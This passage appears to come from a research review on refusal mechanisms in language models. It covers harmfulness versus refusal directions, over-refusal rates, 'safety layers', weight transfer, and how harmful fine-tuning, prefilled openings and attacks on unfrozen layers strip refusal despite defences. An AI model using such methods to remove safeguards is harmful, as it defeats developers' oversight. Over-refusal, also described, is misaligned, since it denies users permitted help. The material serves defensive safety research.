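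*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety reasons, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest. But steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The paper's proposed explanation is that all refusals share a common core, while features specific to each kind affect how the model words the refusal.

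### Separating harmfulness from refusal

The standard comparison of harmful and harmless instructions mixes harmfulness with refusal, because a well-trained chat model usually refuses the harmful instructions and answers the harmless ones. Researchers can separate the two properties only with the less common cases, where the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for harmfulness that differs from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction could lead models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing whether the model treated the instruction as harmful. These different effects are stronger evidence for two representations than a difference in angle would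 be, since two directions can differ in angle and still have the same effect.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multiple languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness direction at the instruction and the refusal direction at a template token after it. Arditi and colleagues also took their direction from template tokens, just before the answer begins, so that direction may reflect the coming refusal more than the harmfulness of the request.

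This separation fits the fine-tuning results of Cao and colleagues, where the harm signal stayed readable at the end of the request but could weaken at the last template token. Zhao and colleagues found that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. They also found that a model can refuse an instruction it represents as harmless.

Base models can already separate harmful from harmless prompts, so post-training may mainly connect that distinction to refusal. Lee and colleagues cite a related 2026 study of several model families, which found that the separation between harmful and harmless prompts was common to the families, but the direction researchers had to remove to change refusal was specific to each model. *HARC* (2026) introduces a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness direction more closely to the refusal direction, so that a request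 represented as harmful is more likely to be refused.

### What over-refusal shows about the two steps

Over-refusal could come from either step. The model might represent a harmless request as harmful, or it might represent the request correctly and refuse anyway.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, favour the first explanation. They trained probes to separate 100 harmful from 100 harmless prompts in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied the probes to 100 harmless prompts of a kind that models tend to refuse. The probes classified these prompts much like the harmful ones. In Llama, the logit lens showed words such as "sure" and "glad" for ordinary prompts, words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" for harmful ones, and both kinds for the over-refused prompts.

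The probe result is also compatible with the second explanation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues read the last token of the input, just before the model starts its answer, and removed harmless prompts that the model refused from the training data. If the models refused most of the harmful prompts, a probe could have learned to detect a coming refusal instead of harmfulness. It would then classify a refused harmless prompt as harmful even if the model represented that prompt as harmless. Probing the end of the instruction as well as the last template token would help distinguish these possibilities.

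Training a model to refuse more harmful requests often makes it refuse more harmless ones too, which is called over-refusal. On three sets of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, the original Llama-3-8B refused an average of 40 percent. One defence lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 13.7 to 5.5 percent but raised over-refusal to 76 percent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method reduced both, to 8.6 percent for jailbreaks and 25.4 percent for over-refusal. Their training puts less weight on harmful examples that resemble over-refused ones, and it teaches the model to refuse after seeing more context. These results suggest that a model can refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, although the improvement was much smaller in Qwen.

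### Safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "safety layers" in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. To find the depth at which aligned models begin to treat harmful and ordinary requests differently, they recorded the state at the last token after every layer. They then measured the cosine similarity of these states for pairs of ordinary requests and for pairs of one ordinary and one harmful request.

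Suppose the average similarity at some layer is 0.9 for ordinary–ordinary pairs and 0.7 for ordinary–harmful pairs. These correspond to angles of about 26 and 46 degrees, a gap of about 20 degrees. In the real models, the gap was almost zero in the first layers, then widened over a range of layers and levelled off. The researchers used the range where it widened as a first estimate of the safety layers.

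To find the edges more precisely, they multiplied the weights of a candidate band of layers by a constant and counted how many of 731 harmless but alarmingly worded requests the model refused. They expected that strengthening the safety layers with a constant above 1 would cause more over-refusal. They then extended the band one layer at a time. Adding another safety layer should raise over-refusal further, while adding any other layer should dilute the effect, so they placed the upper edge where over-refusal peaked. For a constant below 1, they looked for the lowest count instead.

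The final bands were:

| Model | Total layers | Safety layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 19–38% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 6–14 | 19–44% |
| Gemma-2B | 18 | 6–11 | 33–61% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 11–15 | 34–47% |

The paper describes these layers as in the middle of the model, although both Llama bands start less than a fifth of the way through. Three of the four bands start at layer 6, which in Gemma is a third of the way through because it has only 18 layers.

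In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated both parts of the method. For the similarity test, they replaced the original harmful questions with nine other sets, and in all four models the gap appeared, widened and levelled off at about the same depths as before.

They could not reproduce the exact edges. The original code for judging refusals was unavailable, so they used keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge, which agreed closely with a human rater. Neither method reproduced the original refusal count for the unmodified Llama-2. When they tried two other sets of alarming but harmless requests, over-refusal peaked in several places, which differed between datasets. The possible upper edges included layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama-2, and layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama-3. The lower edge near layer 6 is therefore better supported than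 an upper edge at exactly layer 12 or 14.

### Does alignment training create the distinction?

Li, Yao and colleagues also ran the similarity test on base models and found no comparable gap. In slides summarising the paper, Baek concludes that safety layers seem to emerge from alignment training and notes that Phi-3's developers did not release a base version for comparison. The base-model result appears to conflict with the probes that separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in base models as in aligned ones.

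The two findings are compatible because cosine similarity compares whole states, while a probe can pick out one small component. Suppose that in a base model every ordinary request has the state (10, 0) and every harmful one has (10, 1). A probe that reads the second number separates them perfectly, but the angle between them is only 6 degrees. Two real requests about different subjects could easily differ by more than that. If alignment training raises the second number for harmful requests to 8, the angle grows to 39 degrees and cosine similarity shows a large gap. The probe's accuracy doesn't change because it was already perfect.

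On this reading, the safety layers start where the difference between harmful and ordinary requests becomes large relative to the rest of the model's state. The model could have detected harm in an earlier layer or at an earlier token, in a component too small to affect the average angle. A large difference could reflect preparation to refuse as well as recognition of harm, because the test uses the last token and compares harmful requests that aligned models usually refuse with ordinary ones that they usually answer.

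### Moving refusal from one model to another

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari tested weights instead of states. They copied selected weights from an aligned model into an unaligned model with the same architecture and counted how many refusals this restored. They did this with two pairs of models, one based on Qwen with 28 layers and the other based on Llama-3.1-8B with 32 layers. The aligned model in the Qwen pair, RealSafe-R1-7B, had received safety training on about 15,000 examples.

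For each of three benchmarks of harmful requests, the researchers kept 30 prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered. They first copied all the attention weights or all the MLP weights:

| Pair | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Qwen | MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Llama | Attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |

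The figures are refusals out of 30. In every comparison, copying the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. MLP blocks also contain more weights, about four times as many in Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference may partly reflect how much of the model the researchers copied. The result also doesn't show that attention is unimportant, because the hybrid with copied MLP weights kept the unaligned model's attention weights, which may already have been good enough to bring information about the request to the last token.

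The researchers then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers. They first copied the block that restored the most refusals, then kept adding whichever remaining block helped most until they had copied them all. They ran this search once for each combination of model pair and benchmark, and in all six searches the first block they copied was layers 8 to 11.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. On SGXSTest, layers 8 to 11 tied with four other blocks in the Qwen pair, at 3 refusals each, and no single block restored any refusals in the Llama pair. The researchers broke ties by counting other safe answers, which decided two of the six first choices. The three searches within each pair used the same two models, so they were not independent tests.

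On their own, layers 8 to 11 restored 7, 3 and 10 refusals in the Qwen pair but only 2, 0 and 1 in the Llama pair. The pairs also differed when half the network was copied, including attention. In the Llama pair, the first half restored 18, 2 and 10 refusals, and the second half restored 0, 2 and 0. In the Qwen pair, the second half did as well as the first or better, restoring 9, 11 and 18 refusals compared with 8, 11 and 10. The second half's large effect in the Qwen pair and very small effect in the Llama pair would be hard to explain if the block near layer 8 mattered in the same way in both.

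The effects of the blocks were also not additive. In the Qwen pair, six of the seven MLP blocks together restored 24 refusals on TwinPrompt, and adding the last one lowered the count to 19. In the Llama pair, adding a seventh block halved the number of refusals on SGXSTest from 8 to 4. In five of the six searches, adding a block reduced refusals at least once. Copying layer 8 alone in the Qwen pair restored 6 refusals on AdvBench, but copying layers 8 and 9 together restored only 2. A block's effect therefore depends on which other blocks the model already contains, so ranking blocks by their individual effects can be misleading.

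Because 30 prompts is a small set, the researchers repeated the experiment on the Qwen pair with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Copying all the MLP weights restored 61 refusals, while copying the attention weights restored 8. Layers 8 to 11 were again the most effective single block, with 13 refusals, but layers 20 to 23 restored almost as many, with 11. Copying all the MLP weights also made the model refuse 33 of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention weights. Layers 8 to 11 alone made it refuse only one harmless prompt, but they restored only a small part of the refusal behaviour.

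The larger test makes the advantage of MLP weights more convincing for this pair. However, the researchers again selected prompts on which the two original models disagreed, so the test does not show how the hybrids behave on an ordinary sample of prompts.

### Sparse safety-critical parameters

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for individual weights instead of layers. They found that the weights most important for safety made up only about 3 percent of a model's parameters. They also broke weight matrices into ranks, the independent directions in which a matrix acts, and found that about 2.5 percent of these were critical for safety. Safety and general ability were easier to separate in MLP blocks than in attention blocks, which fits the results of the weight transfers.

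Wei and colleagues used two scores to find these weights. SNIP estimates how much removing a weight would change the model's loss on examples of refusals to harmful requests, and Wanda estimates how much it would change a layer's output. They ranked the weights within each matrix, selected the top few percent, and excluded those also important for ordinary tasks. Because they initially selected the same share from every matrix, this method does not show that safety is concentrated at any particular depth.

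Li, Su and colleagues tested whether different harmful prompts lead to the same weights. They built ten datasets and measured the overlap between the resulting selections:

overlap = number of weights in all ten selections / number of weights in at least one selection

For SNIP's top 1 percent of weights in Llama-2-7B, the overlap was 0.29. Two random selections of 1 percent would have an overlap of only about 0.005, so the method does find some of the same weights each time. Removing weights that were also among the top 2 percent for ordinary tasks reduced the overlap to 0.18, so many of the weights that looked consistently important for safety were also important for general ability. Some shared weights are to be expected, because a model needs general language skills to understand a harmful request.

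The amount of overlap also depends on the score used to select the weights. Wanda's selections had overlaps of 0.55 to 0.72, which fell to between 0.25 and 0.37 when the weights for ordinary tasks were excluded. For both SNIP and Wanda, selections tended to be more alike when the datasets covered similar kinds of harm. Li, Su and colleagues suggest that safety may be spread across weights that change with the input, or that a safety region exists but has no sharp boundary. A small set of weights could still have a large effect on refusal, but their results cast doubt on the idea that one fixed set handles all harmful requests.

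### Safety concerns before the request ends

Most of the methods described so far either read states at the end of the input or count refusals in the answer. The Jacobian lens can also show what happens while the model is processing the request. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a post-trained Claude model with its base model. After post-training, the lens readouts included the assistant's reactions to a user's message, such as empathy or safety concerns, before the message had ended.

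A model processing a long request can therefore represent a safety concern well before it reaches the template tokens. The lens result does not show that the concern causes a refusal. As in the "past tense" example, the base model may still contain the information even if words for that concern do not appear in its readout.

### Why the methods give different depths

The main methods differ in both what they measure and how precisely they can locate it:

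| Method | What researchers measured | Depth or position | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction (Arditi and colleagues) | Change in refusal after erasing or adding a direction | Erased at all layers, added at one | Refusal depends on the direction, but not necessarily on one layer |
| Harmfulness and refusal directions (Zhao and colleagues) | Effects of steering along each direction | Instruction for harmfulness, template tokens for refusal | The two can change separately |
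| Safety layers (Li, Yao and colleagues) | Similarity of prompt pairs, then over-refusal after scaling weights | Layers 6–12 in Llama-3-8B, with an uncertain upper edge | Harmful and ordinary requests become clearly different in this range |
| Weight transfer (Zong and colleagues) | Refusals restored by aligned weights | MLP layers 8–11 chosen first, usually with other blocks needed | These weights can help restore refusal in an unaligned model |
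| Safety-critical parameters (Wei and colleagues) | Estimated effect of individual weights on refusals | A small share of every weight matrix | Few weights may have a large effect, but the method gives no single depth |
| Jacobian lens (Gurnee and colleagues) | Words that a state makes the model more likely to say | While the model reads the request, from roughly the middle layers onwards | Post-training adds reactions that can be put into words |

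A single model could produce all of these results. For example, a 32-layer model processing the bank-robbery request might add a small harm signal at the word "rob" in layer 4. Attention would carry this signal to the last token, where MLP blocks would strengthen it between layers 6 and 12. Later layers would use the stronger signal to prepare a refusal, and the last layers would turn that into the words "I can't".

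A probe at the word "rob" would detect harm at layer 4. The similarity test would show a widening gap at the last token from layer 6. Copying the MLP weights in layers 8 to 11 from an aligned model into its unaligned counterpart might restore a few refusals, while copying more layers would restore most of them. If researchers damaged the upper layers and then patched in the original states, refusal might return only at layer 15, once the signal was strong enough to survive the damage above. The depths would differ because each test requires a different amount of the process to be complete.

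The evidence does not yet establish this sequence in a real model. The safety-layer band for Llama-3-8B overlaps with the block that Zong and colleagues selected in a Llama-3.1-8B pair, but this does not show that they are the same mechanism. The block alone restored at most 2 of 30 refusals in that pair. Comparing them directly would require applying the similarity test, probes, steering and weight transfers to the same pair of models, using the same requests and token positions.

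## Does refusal survive further training, and can protecting certain layers preserve it?

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI's customers could fine-tune online without access to its weights. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, for less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning the models on ten examples that contained nothing harmful, but taught them to put obedience first, had much the same effect. Screening customers' data for harmful text could easily miss such examples. Everyday instruction data such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened refusal, though less.

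The researchers suggested two explanations for the effect of harmless data. The model might forget its safety training, or learning to be more helpful might conflict with that training. Results on newer models are evidence against the first explanation, at least if forgetting means losing the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Which harmless data weaken refusal

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, on five harmless datasets. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. This happened in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned versions.

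Training on collections of general instructions weakened refusal most. The researchers trained adapters on seven of the models, three times for each dataset. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18, and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. School maths problems and medical exam questions usually changed compliance with harmful requests by only a few points. But the maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B, so a provider can't assume that maths data is safe for every model. Training all the weights instead of an adapter weakened refusal more, and left two models complying with 41 to 84 percent of harmful requests.

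The random seed also affected the results. Runs that differed only in their seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and sometimes as much as 26. A safety test on one fine-tuned model therefore doesn't reliably predict how safe another will be, even if both were trained on the same data.

In the models whose refusals weakened, the harm signal stayed intact at the end of the request but shrank at the last template token. At that token, they began to differ from the still-refusing models 30 to 69 percent of the way through the network, depending on the model, and the signal was weakest in the last third. In most models the change was visible by the halfway point, so it was not just an effect of word selection in the last layer.

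In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the signal had shrunk by about half after 25 of the 200 training steps, while compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This order is consistent with the weaker signal causing the loss of refusal, but Cao and colleagues did not test this by intervening on the signal. A probe for the length of the request also weakened at this token after every fine-tune, so some of the change is unrelated to harm.

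The signal also varied between requests. On the scale used for the bank request, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), requests that the fine-tuned models answered had a median score of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused. After the Alpaca training, Llama's score for a request for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. Its score for a request about stealing personal information stayed near 1, and it refused. A low score makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Llama's score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined, giving a warning instead of its stock refusal.

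### Token depth and layer depth

Researchers often call safety training "shallow", usually meaning that it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, not that it changes only a few layers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) use the word this way in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Every token passes through the whole network, so safety behaviour concentrated in the first few tokens could still depend on layers at every depth. A refusal mechanism confined to five layers could also affect every token of a long answer.

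The first few words of an answer can make a model look safe even without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of 330 harmful instructions. When researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. The base model had learned during pretraining that such an opening rarely leads to detailed instructions in ordinary text. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by raising the probability of a stock opening and changing little else.

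To see whether it does, the researchers fed harmful answers to aligned models and their base versions, and compared the two models' predictions at each token k:

KL_k = KL(aligned model's prediction for token k, base model's prediction for token k)

The aligned and base models each predicted the kth token of a harmful answer from the request and the answer's first k − 1 tokens. Their predictions differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones, so an aligned model that has already started a harmful answer tends to continue it much as the base model would. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer's opening tokens, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than half.

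Fine-tuning on harmful answers also changes the first words of a response most. The loss for each token is −ln(p), as in pretraining, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. Suppose an aligned model assigns "Sure" a probability of 0.001 as the first word, and a word in the middle of the answer a probability of 0.5. The losses are 6.9 and 0.69, so the first word produces the larger update. Qi and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two training steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

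They proposed two remedies. One adds training examples in which the answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The other limits how far fine-tuning can shift the probabilities of the first few tokens. The first made models more robust mainly against jailbreaks, and the second against fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training in stages also affects later parts of the answer. Its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100, averaged over three models, was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard preference training. The models also became harder to trick with a prewritten harmful opening.

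A model may still recognise harm deep into a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn and inserts them partway through an answer. Probes separated harmful from harmless content much better at these tokens than at the generated text around them, and the separation grew as the answer got longer.

None of these experiments shows which layers to protect. A penalty on the first few tokens could involve changes anywhere in the network, and if half the layers are frozen, training the other half can still change the first word.

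### What harmful fine-tuning leaves intact

Lee and colleagues directly tested whether protecting layers preserves refusal. They used six chat models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (built on the same Llama base), OLMo-2 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They trained adapters on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, using three random seeds for each number. Before this training, the models refused at least 91 percent of harmful test requests. After training on 100 examples, none refused more than 6 percent.

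After the attack, probes trained on the original models still separated most harmful prompts from harmless ones, much as probes do in base models, but they needed new thresholds. Resetting the threshold with harmless examples raised the average accuracy on new prompts from 60 to 71 percent for the damaged Llama. This partly restores the probe's usefulness as a monitor, but it doesn't make the model refuse.

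Patching the original model's state into the damaged one brought refusals back. Lee and colleagues defined the recovery depth as the shallowest tested layer where a patch restored at least half as many refusals as a patch at the last layer. In one set of Llama runs with 100 examples, a patch at layer 12 restored refusal for at most 5 percent of requests, and a patch at layer 15 restored it for 77 to 91 percent. The recovery depth was layer 15 for all three seeds.

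The recovery depth depends partly on the attack. In a separate set of Llama runs, it averaged layer 12 after five examples and layer 17 after a hundred. It also does not match the point where the original model finishes writing its refusal direction into the residual stream. Lee and colleagues located that point in four models, and it was above the recovery depth in two and below it in the other two.

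The patched state contains information about the particular request as well as a general tendency to refuse. Patches in the middle layers of Llama restored nearly all of the refusals when the state came from the same request, but about half when it came from a different harmful request. At layer 27, states from either source worked about equally well.

### Freezing layers against a harmful fine-tune

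If an undamaged state at layer 15 is enough to restore refusal, protecting the layers that produce that state seems sensible. Li, Yao and colleagues had already proposed freezing their safety layers during fine-tuning. This largely preserved refusal, but they tested it with ordinary instructions and with data that plants a hidden trigger, not with an attempt to remove refusal.

Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to roughly the recovery depth and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. The attacker needed no special technique and simply trained the layers that were still free to change. The researchers counted explicit refusals and separately used Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. The table gives both as percentages, with ranges over three runs:

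| Model | Frozen layers | Refusals, original model | Refusals, attack with freezing | Unsafe answers, attack without freezing | Unsafe answers, attack with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 |
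| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 |

Freezing preserved almost no explicit refusals in any model. The result was the same when the researchers trained Llama's remaining weights in full instead of using an adapter. They also tested the bands that Li, Yao and colleagues had published on the same four models. Refusal rates ended at 0 to 19 percent, and the published band did not clearly outperform an equally wide band elsewhere in the network in any of them.

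However, freezing reduced unsafe answers in all six models. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had almost no such effect in most of them, so the position of the frozen layers mattered. Many of the extra safe answers repeated the request and then commented on it instead of refusing outright. For example, when asked for a program to steal data from a company, the attacked Llama repeated the request and called it "highly illegal and unethical". Answers that Llama Guard rated safe but that contained no recognised refusal phrase rose from 131 to 535 out of 1,800. They made up more than half of OLMo-2-13B's answers, but only 9 percent of Llama's. A refusal rate near zero therefore overstates the harm in some of these models, though most still gave unsafe answers to the majority of requests.

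### Where the damage moves

To find out how the attack worked around the frozen layers, Lee and colleagues repeated the patching test on Llama with different numbers of layers frozen:

| Frozen layers | Recovery depth after the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–11 | 15–18 |
| 0–17 | 27–28 |
| 0–23 | 29–30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or above |

Freezing layers 0 to 5 had no effect, because the attack could still damage layers 6 to 15. Once the frozen layers included layer 15, the recovery depth increased by about 12 layers.

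Freezing layers 0 to 17 made some shift in the recovery point inevitable, because recovery could then begin only at layer 18 or above. But it could still have begun before layer 27. Patches at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusals, so much of the damage must have been above those layers.

Patching in the opposite direction confirmed this. When the researchers copied states from the frozen-and-attacked Llama into the original model, refusal fell from at least 93 percent to zero at layers 28, 30 and 31. When they copied states from a harmlessly fine-tuned model at the same layers, refusal was still 70 to 85 percent.

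The evidence for relocation is weaker in the other models, which the researchers tested with only one frozen region each. Recovery moved to a depth two layers above the frozen region in Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, two or three in OLMo-2-13B, four in Yi and four to nine in Qwen. In OLMo-2-7B, one of the three unrestricted runs already had a recovery depth of 18, the same as after freezing.

The Llama results also help explain why patching the lower half of the network can restore refusal even though freezing it during an attack fails to protect refusal. An unrestricted attack changes both halves, but its changes to the upper half are too weak to prevent refusal when the lower half is intact. If the lower half is frozen, training changes the upper half more. Freezing more layers reduced the total change to Llama's weights, but the average change to each trainable matrix was up to 1.57 times as large.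 The recovery depth therefore shows where one attack did its damage, not which layers every attack must use. Hase and colleagues had similarly found that tracing a fact to particular layers doesn't show which layers are best to edit.

An attacker who can change only the lowest layers can also succeed. When only the bottom four layers were trainable, refusal rates fell to between 0 and 32 percent across the six models, and Llama Guard rated 50 to 95 percent of answers unsafe. Freezing only a middle band of layers leaves the bottom layers open to this attack.

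### When freezing works

Freezing layers can preserve refusal if the model is trained on only a few harmful examples. In Llama, the protection held at five and ten examples but had collapsed by 25. After 25 examples, the refusal rate was 95 to 98 percent in OLMo-2-7B, 21 to 52 percent in Tulu and 33 to 60 percent in Qwen. The results for the other two models are hard to interpret, because in Yi freezing layers at the other end of the model worked nearly as well, and in OLMo-2-13B training on a few harmful examples failed to remove refusal even without freezing.

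This could help a provider whose customer accidentally includes some harmful training data. Lee and colleagues tested it on Llama with 100 training examples, most of them harmless examples of an ordinary task. With 5 percent harmful examples, the frozen model still refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests, compared with at most 10 percent for the unprotected model. It also learned the task nearly as well, with its average loss on new task answers falling from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 for the unprotected model. With 15 percent harmful examples, the frozen model's refusal rate dropped to between 8 and 14 percent.

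It isn't clear whether the percentage or the number of harmful examples matters more. Five percent of 100 examples is only five, and the frozen model's refusal had already survived training on five harmful examples alone. At the same rate, a customer's dataset of 10,000 examples would contain 500 harmful ones, far more than any of these tests used.

The two OLMo models also kept many refusals after training on 100 harmful examples if all but the last one or two layers were frozen. When only the last two layers could change, OLMo-2-7B refused 33 to 50 percent of harmful requests and OLMo-2-13B refused 71 to 78 percent. When only the last layer could change, the rates were 66 to 73 percent and 90 to 96 percent. The other four models refused 13 percent or less even when only the last layer could change. The researchers don't explain the difference. Freezing this much of a model could also limit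 what a customer can teach it.

### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues also tested a repair that edits a model's weights after fine-tuning, and although it restored refusal in four models, an informed attacker defeated it. From these failures they derive five checks for anyone who wants to turn a finding about location into a defence:

1. Tell the attacker about the defence. Freezing looked effective until the researchers trained the remaining layers on harmful data.
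2. Report the range in which the defence works. Freezing protects Llama at five harmful examples and fails at a hundred.
3. Test harmless requests as well. One attempted repair made Qwen refuse 98 percent of harmful requests, but also 66 percent of plainly harmless ones.
4. Compare the defence with a control of the same size. Against informed attackers, one published style of repair did no better than simply shrinking the fine-tuning update by the same amount.
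5. Give the defender a way to notice failure. A warning signal based on the weight changes missed 11 of 14 failed repairs on Llama.

All the attacks in the study used the same training method and the same collection of harmful examples, and the researchers ran the full series of freezing tests only on Llama. These limits matter more for the claim about where the damage moves than for the finding that freezing fails, which the researchers saw in all six models.

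### Protecting directions instead of layers

Freezing prevents any change to the protected layers, including changes that have nothing to do with safety. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, try to protect only the directions that control refusal. They leave the model's weights fixed and train small edits to its internal states, with a penalty for edits along those directions:

loss = task loss + λ × average of |Pδ|²

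Here δ is the edit to a state, and P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. If a state has two numbers and the first controls refusal, an edit of (3, 4) has a penalty of 9λ, while an edit of (0, 5) has none.

In their main test, Asif and Amiri fine-tuned five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on ten synthetic harmful examples. Llama-3.1-8B then gave harmful answers to 69 to 75 percent of requests on three benchmarks when trained with ordinary adapters, compared with 0.9 to 2 percent when trained with RefusalGuard. The RefusalGuard version was less accurate on maths problems, at 67 percent instead of 76. Asif and Amiri also fine-tuned models on harmless maths, medical and general instruction data to check whether the method preserved refusal during normal use.

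Ten harmful examples is a mild test, since freezing layers alone also protected Llama at that number. Every method was tested on the same examples, so the comparison did not include an attacker who chooses data to get around the penalty. The scores also conflict. Llama with RefusalGuard refused at least 98 percent of requests on each benchmark, yet 21 to 33 percent of its answers scored at or near the top of a separate harmfulness scale. At least one of these measures must be wrong about many answers.

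Other evidence suggests that preserving one direction may not be enough. Lee and colleagues added the original refusal direction back into damaged models. In Llama, the best version of this method restored refusal to only 37 percent, compared with 92 percent in the original model. In OLMo-2-13B, however, restoring a single direction in the middle of the network worked nearly as well as restoring the whole state. RefusalGuard protects several directions and acts during training instead of afterwards, so this result does not rule out that it works. But the number of directions that need protection may differ between models.

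### The refusal direction can move

Fine-tuning can also move the layer where refusal is easiest to control, so a defence aimed at one layer has to allow for this. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the refusal direction in five publicly available models that developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. They used Arditi and colleagues' search method, which picks one layer and one token position. In Llama-2, the chosen layer moved from 14 to 13 after medical training and to 12 after legal or financial training. In Gemma-2, it moved from 31 to 21 after medical training and stayed at 31 after financial training. The chosen token position changed in four of the five models.

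The search always picks a single layer, so a small change in the scores could move the result between two nearly equal layers. But in the medical Llama-2, a repair worked better at the new layer than at the old one. Chhabra and colleagues strengthened the original model's refusal direction in the weights of one layer, then attacked the repaired model with prompts found by an automated search. The attacks succeeded 31 percent of the time without the repair, 20 percent with it at layer 14 (the old location), and 4 percent with it at layer 13 (the new one).

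Their full method, SPECTRA, changes a layer's weight matrix W without further training:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

The vector r is the original refusal direction, α sets the strength of the change, and Π projects onto the directions in which the layer's output varies most on harmful requests. For an output h, the change adds α(r · Πh) to the stream's component along r. Since r · Πh should be smaller for a harmless request, the push towards refusal should be smaller too.

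SPECTRA lowered the success rate of the automated attack from 36 to 0 percent in one Gemma model and from 66 to 1 percent in the other. It helped less in the legal and financial versions of Llama-2, where 43 and 47 percent of attacks still succeeded. False refusals of harmless instructions rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. The researchers tested it on models fine-tuned for harmless purposes, using three known jailbreak methods and altered sampling settings. They did not test it on models deliberately fine-tuned to remove refusal, and they expect that sufficiently adaptive attacks could get around it.

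Other defences change the model's training without targeting particular layers. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* proposes keeping a code-writing model's preferences between possible responses close to the aligned model's during fine-tuning. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram and Fang (2026) applied two defences during Llama-2-7B's original safety training, then attacked the model with a mixture of harmless and harmful data. One defence made the model's internal states harder to disturb, and the other simulated harmful updates and trained the model to resist them. Combining them gave the lowest harmfulness score, but simulating harmful updates alone preserved the most refusals, at 50 percent. As with freezing, the best defence depended on whether the researchers measured refusals or harmful content.

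### Predicting which models will lose their refusals

It would be useful to know how fragile a model is before anyone fine-tunes it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, from a team that overlaps with the one behind the freezing study, propose a score for this:

fragility = Σ (l/L) × |d_l| × (1 − |cos(v_l, r_l)|)

At each layer l of an L-layer model, v_l is the direction in which the aligned model's states vary most compared with the base model's, d_l measures how well that direction separates harmful from harmless requests, and r_l is the refusal direction. The score is high when late layers strongly separate the two kinds of request along directions that differ from the refusal direction.

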